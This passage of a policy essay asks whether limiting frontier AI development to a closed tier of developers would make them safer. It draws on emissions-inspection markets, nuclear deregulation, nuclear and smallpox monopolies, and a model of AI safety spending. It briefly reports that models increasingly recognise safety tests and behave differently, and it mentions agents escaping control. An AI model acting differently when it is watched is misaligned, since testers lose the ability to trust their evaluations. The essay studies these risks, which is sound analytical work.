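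Critics doubt that developers copy each other's more demanding commitments, because a framework takes little work to write but a pause means losing market share. In February 2026, Anthropic, the company that began the race to the top, weakened its own pledge to pause, which partly bore out Miotti's early objection. Developers can also copy each other's recklessness, as the paired players did in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where recklessness spread in the same way as caution.

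The claim is most plausible for safety that customers want and can see. A bank will pay for an agent that does not leak its records. Few customers will pay extra for research on how to stop a future system from escaping, because that research protects everyone, including people who buy from a rival. This difference between harm to the buyer and harm to others also helps explain why evidence from other industries is mixed.

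### Inspectors who compete for drivers

Vehicle emissions tests are meant to prevent harm to others, since everybody nearby breathes the exhaust, but the driver wants to pass. Many American states license private garages to do the testing, and those garages also want the driver's repair business.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages could not compete on price. For each garage, the researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Cars passed 93 per cent of the time on average, and each additional rival raised that by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after allowing for the car's age, mileage and model and for the neighbourhood. Since only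 seven cars in 100 fail, one more rival lets through about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival has roughly three times that effect.

Several further results suggest that cheating is the cause. Garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, and so have no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. The effect of nearby competitors was concentrated in cars from model year 2000 or earlier, whose test is easier to fake, and almost vanished for newer ones. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

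For each extra rival, a garage in its first year raised its pass rate by 0.22 points more than an established one did. Forty per cent of new garages closed within a year, so they had little future business to protect, which fits the franchise-value argument. This also supports the case for restricting entry to a closed tier, since a ban would keep out the firms with least to lose.

The New York evidence is less informative about monopoly itself, because a garage with no rival within two blocks may have one half a mile away, and most of the state's drivers have plenty of choice. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a better test in Chile, where the government decides by public tender how many firms serve each local market. About half of the more than 50 markets have a single firm. Between 2013 and 2024 the government added a competitor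 in 13 of them, and the researchers followed the same vehicles and firms before and after, using 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old.

A new competitor raised the chance that a vehicle passed inspection at an existing firm by nearly 10 percentage points. The inspection included a safety check and an emissions check, and the pass rate for each rose by about 5 points. Before the competitor entered, 90 per cent of vehicles had passed the emissions check, so existing firms now turned away about half as many polluting vehicles. The change began at least six months before the newcomer opened, which suggests that existing firms were building a reputation for leniency. The effect was largest where the newcomer ended a monopoly, and further competitors added little. Air pollution in the affected areas rose by about 20 per cent.

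This explains why the New York effect is so small. Garages there were already competing, and most of the damage occurred when the first rival entered. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competitors, they too found almost no effect. They recommend giving each market to one firm, and estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31 per cent higher than they would be if this were done.

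For a closed tier, the Chilean result suggests that one member would be better than two, and that cutting ten developers to three would achieve little. But a Chilean monopolist wins its place in a tender that fixes its price, the government can revoke its concession, and officials can compare it with similar firms in dozens of other markets. It also judges other people's cars, whereas a sole AI developer would be judging its own product, which it wants to sell, and officials would have no similar firm to compare it with.

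The closest parallel in AI is a model that refuses dangerous requests. A company whose model refuses to help break into a computer network may lose customers to a company with a more compliant model, while the break-in harms someone else. Having no rival would remove that pressure. The parallel is weaker for unreliable products, because customers who bear the harm can protect themselves to some extent even when the safety certificate is worthless. Barahona and colleagues found no evidence that lenient safety checks led to more road accidents, and they suggest that drivers discover mechanical faults themselves and either repair them or drive more cautiously.

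Research on carmakers has reached a similar conclusion to the garage studies. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes researchers who compared on-road emissions with legal standards and linked fiercer competition to more cheating. They measured competition by a carmaker's market share and by the number of similar models available to buyers.

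### Nuclear plants without guaranteed prices

In the nuclear industry an accident also costs the operator a great deal, and competition does not seem to have made plants more dangerous. For decades regulated utilities ran all American reactors and charged prices that covered their costs. From the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent companies that had to sell their power at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety.

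*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales, to separate the effect of the sales from nationwide changes in safety. Hausman found that the sold reactors had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and that their workers received less radiation. These reactors also produced more electricity, by about 10 percentage points according to earlier research she cites, so the safety improvement did not come from running them less.

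Her explanation is close to the franchise-value argument. A reactor costs little to run once built, so every day of operation is very profitable. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earned $30 above its running costs on each megawatt-hour, a shutdown would cost its owner $720,000 a day. A utility whose regulator let it recover its costs from customers would feel much less of that loss. A monopoly with guaranteed income can therefore be careless, because the guarantee removes the penalty for failure. Founders of a tier who promised a sole developer a fixed return to keep it from chasing profit could weaken its reasons for care in the same way.

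The size of the improvement is in doubt. Lei and Tsai replicated the study in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) and found a much smaller effect on unplanned reactor shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems with the data and methods. The effect was not statistically significant when they used only the years before 2008 or left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman defended her work in a short reply published alongside the replication. The evidence that the sales made the plants safer is weak, but the conclusion that they did not make the plants visibly less safe is more secure.

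The study also doesn't compare one operator with many. The reactors moved into competitive markets while their ownership became more concentrated. Davis and Wolfram (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, note that most companies had once owned only one or two reactors, but after the sales the three largest controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Any safety gain could therefore come partly from large operators spreading good practice across many sites. A tier that merged several developers might gain in the same way, though reactor companies learn from decades of running nearly identical machines, whereas each new AI system differs from the last.

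Hausman qualifies her findings in a summary for a London School of Economics blog. Nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, so she relies on smaller events that probably rise and fall with it. Owners do not pay the full cost of a disaster, because the law limits their liability. The mechanism also needs a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant, because the fear of a shutdown makes safety profitable. No American agency had that power over AI developers in 2026. A tier's founders could create such an agency, but it would have to be willing to stop the country's only developer.

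She also warns that the result may not hold for a plant that is about to close, because an owner with no future profits has less reason to pay for repairs. The same would apply to a tier member whose licence was about to expire or that expected to lose its place to a competitor. Fixed-term licences make it easier to remove a careless member, but they also give every member a final period in which it has little future profit to protect.

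### Safety spending in the AI industry

There is very little evidence of this kind about AI itself. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a formal model in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. Firms lose money when the chatbot does something harmful, such as giving a customer false legal advice. The provider first trains the model, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Finally, the firms compete for customers and can reduce their losses from accidents by collecting data and doing further safety training. The provider suffers no direct loss from accidents, but it invests in safety because firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model.

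Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the whole industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals. But in his formula, each firm spends less as the number of firms grows, because each sells less and so loses less from a faulty chatbot. The table applies the formula to firms whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical) and whose accident rate halves whenever safety data doubles. Tsoy assumes at least two firms, and the first row extends his formula to one.

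| Competing firms | Safety training behind each firm's product, compared with a single firm | Compared with what would maximise industry profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Equal |
| 2 | 92% | 15% more |
| 5 | 76% | 53% more |
| 10 | 62% | Twice as much |

The tier's members, however, would be in the provider's position, and Tsoy finds that providers tend to spend too little on safety training. The provider pays for all of its safety training but keeps only part of the benefit, because the firms bargain for the rest. Suppose the provider charges by subscription, keeps half of the gain, and has data that is moderately useful for the firms' own tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). If the firms also do some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. If it had the power to keep 80 per cent of the gain, it would collect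 64 per cent as much. By this reasoning, a closed tier could raise spending on ordinary reliability, because outsiders with few other suppliers would have to let the members keep more of the gain. The outsiders would pay for the extra reliability through higher fees.

Adding rival providers does not change the result much. Tsoy sketches a version with several of them, in which a firm can threaten to switch. Fees fall, but the providers spend the same amount on safety. Tsoy assumes some obstacle to switching, because otherwise the providers would compete away all their profit and leave the market. This is a short extension and not a full analysis, so it gives only mild support to the view that the number of developers matters less than whether customers feel the harm.

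Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes. The accidents in his model are frequent and small enough for firms to learn from, and the firm that deploys the model pays for them. An agent that escapes control would meet none of these conditions, and since most of its victims would not be customers, no fee would reflect their losses. His analysis therefore applies to accidents such as a chatbot misleading a traveller, but it cannot show whether a monopoly would prepare for the dangers that a closed tier is meant to prevent.

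In a report written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio and colleagues take a less favourable view of competition. They say it pushes developers to put speed before safety, but admit that direct evidence is scarce. They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Safety testing before release has also become harder, they say, because models more often recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. This is a particular problem for the franchise-value argument, because a developer with a great deal to lose is careful only about dangers it knows of. If its tests are unreliable, it may take a gamble without realising it.

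This gap would be hard to fill. Hausman could compare reactors because half of them stayed under the old rules, and Barahona and colleagues had dozens of markets that changed at different times. Frontier AI is one worldwide market with a handful of developers. If governments closed it to new entrants, researchers would have no comparison group for judging whether the developers inside had become more careful.

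### When the monopolist is a state

All of these arguments concern firms with profits to protect. A state project would have no existing product whose sales it might replace, and it could not go bankrupt, so neither the replacement effect nor franchise value would give it a reason to wait. Its reasons to hurry would be military strength or prestige, which depend on what other states are doing. A government with no domestic competitor could therefore feel as much pressure as a company with several.

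A state may have stronger reasons to be careful than a firm does. A government answers for harm to all its citizens, including those who never use its AI systems, so it has some reason to count losses that a private monopolist ignores. It has much less reason to count harm to people abroad. Its officials can also lose their jobs after an accident if the public hears about it, which is less likely when the project is secret.

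Car inspections offer some evidence in the state's favour. Barahona and colleagues cite a study of California in which state officials rejected cars more than twice as often as private garages did. Salaried officials gain nothing by pleasing drivers, and a state AI project would likewise have little reason to loosen its safeguards to attract customers. But the Californian officials had no stake in the cars, whereas the head of a state AI project and the ministers who paid for it would want it to succeed.

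Independent inspection is more important when the monopolist is a state, and harder to arrange. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies after years of criticism that promoting the industry had weakened its regulation. A government that built its own AI agents would face the same conflict, and it could also classify the evidence.

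The Chilean system suggests an arrangement between the two. The state could choose a private developer by tender, fix the price of access, publish the developer's safety record and revoke its licence after a serious failure. The developer would have a valuable franchise to lose, and the public would not depend on its goodwill. But the threat to revoke the licence works only if someone else can take over. Chile has other inspection firms ready to bid, whereas a government with a single AI developer would have to keep funding a second qualified team and give it access to the chips and the research. That team would have a strong reason to want the first one to fail.

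## What did earlier closed groups do with dangerous technology?

Governments have restricted dangerous technology to a few holders before. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear-armed states and barred its other members from building nuclear weapons. Since the early 1980s, only two laboratories have been allowed to hold smallpox virus. These cases bear, in turn, on whether a closed tier would lead a sole developer to slow down, a small group to race less, or a few custodians to have fewer accidents. Three cases are too few to settle these questions, but they show that closing entry can reduce the number of competitors without slowing them or making them safer.

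### The Manhattan Project after its rival dropped out

American and British scientists began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in early 1944 that he could not treat this conclusion as final while some evidence still contradicted it.

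Better evidence came in November 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured German research papers in Strasbourg. According to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, later called them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. He noted that this was eight months before the first American test.

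The project still had much of its work to do. B Reactor, the first large plutonium reactor, started up in September 1944 and sent its first plutonium to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in February 1945, according to the Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* (2020). By then the race with Germany had ended. The laboratory tested a bomb in July, and in August the United States dropped two on Japan, which lacked the resources to build its own.

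Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos because the German threat had gone. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* hearing Groves say over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat asked to leave at the end of the year and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos had forbidden him to discuss his reasons, so his colleagues could not debate them with him.

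Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. Rotblat found that the most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would end the war with Japan and save American lives, and some feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. *Always the Target*, an essay from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, adds that the scientists believed they were racing Germany, while Groves implied afterwards that Japan had always been the target.

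The work after November 1944 was hardly a race, because no rival could have got ahead. But the Manhattan Project still hurried, because the United States was at war and finishing the bomb sooner might have saved lives. This weakens the assumption, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that a sole developer will slow down. Groves's caution about the intelligence suggests a second difficulty. Members of a closed tier could never be certain that no outsider was secretly building an agent, and anyone who wanted to keep going could cite that doubt.

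### Four years of nuclear monopoly

After the war the United States had four years without a nuclear rival. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count of US nuclear weapons for each year. The table also includes 1950, the first full year after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

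| Year | Warheads held | Warheads built that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 | 7 |
| 1947 | 13 | 4 |
| 1948 | 50 | 43 |
| 1949 | 170 | 123 |
| 1950 | 299 | 264 |

CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* reposts older estimates that put the totals for 1945 to 1949 at 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. These are higher but show the same slow start and steep rise.

The United States' slow start in its first two years as the sole holder of nuclear weapons was due to reactor and staffing problems rather than caution. Heavy use had swollen the graphite in the three plutonium reactors, so in March 1946 the Army put B Reactor on standby and ran the other two at lower power to make them last. Experienced staff were also leaving Los Alamos. According to the Department of Energy, the Army concluded that the laboratory could no longer keep the more complex of its two bomb designs ready for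 use.

The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in January 1947 and tried to speed up weapon production. *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, reports that the general manager saw an emergency in weapon production and that the commission approved double shifts to build a plant for bomb components. The government restarted B Reactor in 1948 amid growing tension with the Soviet Union. The stockpile rose thirteenfold between 1947 and 1949, with nearly all of the growth before the Soviet test.

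The United States hurried more once it had a nuclear rival. It doubled bomb production in 1950, and on 31 January of that year President Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. But its earlier monopoly had not made it slow down, because it was already competing with the Soviet Union in conventional forces and political influence and expected a Soviet bomb eventually. The members of a closed tier would be in a similar position if they had no competitor in AI agents but their governments were rivals in everything else.

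The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, and it gave the Soviet Union a reason to hurry. Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against his country, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. The United States used some of those four years to seek an international agreement. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government plan of March 1946, compared the country's monopoly with the position it would be in some years later if it had to rely on a purely national policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven proposals for controlling atomic energy between July 1944 and June 1946, including this one and a Soviet plan, none of which took effect.

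The record on accidents is mixed. Two Los Alamos physicists, Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin, received fatal doses of radiation during experiments with the same plutonium core. Daghlian's accident happened in August 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender, and Slotin's in May 1946, so pressure from a close rival did not cause either death. Groves then ordered laboratories to submit written plans for approval before running such experiments.

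The rule had some force. Hewlett and Duncan describe how in March 1947 an official named Walter Williams found that a laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, was running an unapproved experiment with enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner, one of its directors, objected that the order no longer applied and that stopping would cause great damage. Williams stopped the work anyway, and Wigner got approval within two weeks. A halt is easier to impose when no competitor gains from it, which supports the case for a closed tier. But the rule was made only after two people had died, and Williams could enforce it only because he had authority over the laboratory.

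### The five recognised nuclear states

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty is closer to a tier with several members. It recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested weapons before 1967. Other signatories promised not to acquire them and received help with civilian nuclear power in return. The five promised to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race.

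The table uses figures from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*. The 1965 column shows the position before the treaty.

| Holder | 1965 | 1975 | 1985 | 1995 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31,139 | 27,519 | 23,368 | 10,904 | 3,750 |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 6,144 | 19,235 | 38,582 | 18,179 | 4,310 |
| Britain | 271 | 500 | 350 | 234 | 225 |
| France | 32 | 188 | 360 | 500 | 290 |
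| China | 5 | 180 | 222 | 234 | 350 |
| All five | 37,591 | 47,622 | 62,882 | 30,051 | 8,925 |
| Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 20 | 42 | 63 | 435 |

The five members of the closed group held 67 per cent more warheads in 1985 than in 1965, and the two largest arsenals accounted for over 98 per cent of the 1985 total. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the worldwide peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, apparently including retired ones. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports that countries have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, 97 per cent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia. Most of the arms race therefore took place between two members of the group.

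The American stockpile had already peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to NNSA, the agency that maintains the country's warheads. The Soviet Union was far behind and kept building until it overtook the United States, much as a firm that is behind in Fudenberg and Koh's game always races to catch up. Unlike the leader in that game, the United States kept replacing old weapons with better ones instead of waiting. Its stockpile grew again, from 25,830 in 1971 to 28,537 in 1974, as it fitted missiles with several warheads each. Counting warheads therefore understates how long the race in quality lasted.

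Warhead numbers fell steeply only later, and it is unclear how much the treaties contributed. Statista links the decline to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles. Yet the American stockpile shrank by only 6 per cent from 1987 to 1989, then by 36 per cent from 1990 to 1992, as the Soviet Union collapsed. Kristensen and colleagues say officials often credit arms-control agreements for a reduction that happened overwhelmingly in the 1990s.

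Kristensen and Norris add that these agreements have traditionally left out stored warheads and short-range weapons, and have not required anyone to destroy warheads. The same is true of New START, which took effect in 2011 and limited the warheads each side could deploy. It has now expired, and the number of warheads available to the world's armed forces is rising again. The treaties probably helped to keep the decline going and made each side's forces easier for the other to see. But the rivalry had to ease before the numbers fell much, so members of a closed tier may not slow down merely because the rules keep others out.

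Closure did better at limiting the number of nuclear states. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but by 2026 only nine had them. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left in 2003. McNiesh notes in *The History of Global Nuclear Stockpiles* that South Africa secretly built a few weapons and admitted it in 1993, after dismantling them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory, with Ukraine the last to agree, in 1994. The four nuclear states outside the treaty hold about 510 of the world's 12,187 warheads, or 4 per cent, according to Kristensen and colleagues' 2026 estimates.

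Nobody can say how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the treaty. The bomb was expensive, and American promises to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan also gave them less reason to build it. Still, four lasting new nuclear powers in almost 60 years is far fewer than Kennedy feared, and this is the strongest historical evidence for the first step of the tier's safety case. But the last row of the table shows that the outsiders' total grew while the members' total fell.

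The closed group continued to have accidents and false alarms. In September 1980 a fuel explosion at Damascus, Arkansas, killed an American airman and threw a warhead out of its silo. Three years later, Soviet satellites reported sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such risks because each wanted to be able to fire before the other's missiles landed. In 2026, four of the five recognised nuclear states still kept about 2,100 warheads ready to launch at short notice, while India and Pakistan are thought to keep nearly all of theirs in storage. Having fewer nuclear states probably meant fewer places where an accident could happen, but rivalry between the members kept those places dangerous.

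### Two laboratories with smallpox

The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in October 1977, when many laboratories still held the variola virus that causes the disease. The World Health Organization's governing assembly had already begun to reduce the number of these laboratories. It resolved in 1977 that only approved centres should keep the virus and called on other laboratories to comply in 1978, according to the advocacy group Third World Network.

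Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in August 1978 and died in September. She worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory. Her mother caught the disease from her and survived. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the World Health Organization's history of the eradication campaign, records both as laboratory-associated cases.

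The outbreak drew attention to the danger of scattered stocks. In 1979 laboratories around the world agreed to destroy their samples or send them to an approved laboratory, and by the end of 1983 all known stocks were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. The Moscow stock moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a laboratory in Siberia. The assembly had set the policy before the outbreak, so the death probably only hastened consolidation.

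Smallpox is the best case for closure as a way to prevent accidents. British laboratories caused deadly outbreaks in 1973 and 1978, and no laboratory anywhere is known to have infected anyone with the virus since. Safer laboratories must explain some of that improvement, and less work on the virus may too. But when fewer laboratories hold the virus, there are also fewer places it can escape from, and the same reasoning applies to the number of AI projects that might fail.

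It was never certain that smallpox had only two holders. On 1 July 2014, staff at the National Institutes of Health near Washington found vials from the 1950s in a storeroom. Popular Science's *Smallpox Discovered In An Old Lab Freezer* reported that six contained smallpox DNA, and later tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. A worldwide search had missed the vials for 30 years, even though the US government was one of the two official custodians and had strong reason to look.

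The custodians kept the smallpox virus for research. In 1999, governments put off deciding whether to destroy the last stocks until scientists had finished work that required the live virus, as the National Academies explain. The CDC has since studied the genetic material of its 360 distinct samples, and researchers have used live virus to develop tests, vaccines and drugs. In 2018 the United States approved tecovirimat, the first drug for treating smallpox. Infecting people to test it would have been unethical, so its makers tested it in the laboratory and on animals infected with related viruses.

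This is roughly what advocates of a closed tier hope for, with a few supervised groups working on defences. The World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates reviews of proposed experiments and manages inspections of the two smallpox repositories. Its inspectors visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026, according to the WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. The supervision is not perfect, as a freezer holding part of the CDC's collection was out of order for four months in 2021, according to a post on the forum FluTrackers that copies a report to the WHO's smallpox committee. The temporary reprieve of 1999 has also lasted 27 years, because useful research could always justify keeping the virus a little longer. Members of a tier permitted to build agents until alignment work was complete might never agree that it was.

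Limiting smallpox virus to two custodians also did not prevent an arms programme. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons organisation who left for the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet Union produced the virus as a weapon during the 1980s and that VECTOR was one of the sites involved. Alibek is a single insider and historians dispute some details of his account, but Russia admitted in 1992 that it had inherited a secret biological weapons programme. One of the two governments trusted with the virus apparently used its position as cover, and the other did not know how far the work had gone. Inspections of the approved repository would not have revealed work done elsewhere.

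### Where the comparison with AI agents breaks

The first large difference between AI agents and these earlier technologies is commercial value. Laboratories lost little by giving up smallpox samples, because nobody could sell the virus and the disease had been eradicated. Countries that renounced nuclear weapons lost security and prestige, but not a product they could sell. AI agents could do paid work in almost every industry, so outsiders would keep losing income, and members would want to sell access widely. More people could then copy, misuse or study the agents than ever had access to a warhead.

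Civilian power, which has a large market, is the nearest nuclear parallel. The treaty's promise of help with it resembles the plan to let outsiders keep their AI services, and both have the same weakness. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An outsider could likewise use permitted services that write and test AI software to build a banned agent.

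Copying an AI model is far easier than copying a bomb. The United States, with enormous government support in wartime, took 11 months to build B Reactor, and its plutonium still needed processing. Other countries that want a bomb have to build plants, buy uranium and train specialists, and inspectors can look for these activities. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished system and can duplicate it at almost no cost. In this respect an agent resembles smallpox, because anyone with one live sample can grow more. The forgotten vials are therefore a better guide than the nuclear treaty to how well a ban would work after a leak.

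Training a new frontier model is closer to the nuclear case, because it requires many specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could therefore find it easier to stop outsiders from training the strongest agents than to stop them from running stolen ones. That advantage would shrink as better methods reduced the computing power that training needs.

The largest difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI can help to improve itself. A country's existing bombs did not help it design new ones, and once it had enough warheads to survive an attack and strike back, it gained little from more. Britain never held more than about 500, and in 1955 the Soviet Union could threaten the United States with about 200, although the United States had 2,422. Members of a closed tier might never reach a point where further progress gains them little. Agents that do AI research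 would help their owner build better agents, so a few months of secret work could be worth much more than it was to either side in the Cold War.

A sole developer with self-improving agents might keep its monopoly for longer than the four years the United States kept its nuclear monopoly, since it could pull further ahead while outsiders were catching up. If the closed tier had several members, they would have more reason to cheat than the nuclear powers did. Those powers had decades to learn from near misses and negotiate limits between crises, but a takeoff of 18 months would leave little time for either.

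Enforcement would also be different. International inspectors check civilian nuclear sites with cameras, seals and samples, and outside inspectors check the smallpox custodians themselves. The inspectors do not need their own bombs or virus to do this. Members of a closed tier would do their own policing, perhaps with the technology they were policing. These precedents therefore better support a small group of developers under an independent inspector than a group that enforces its own privilege.
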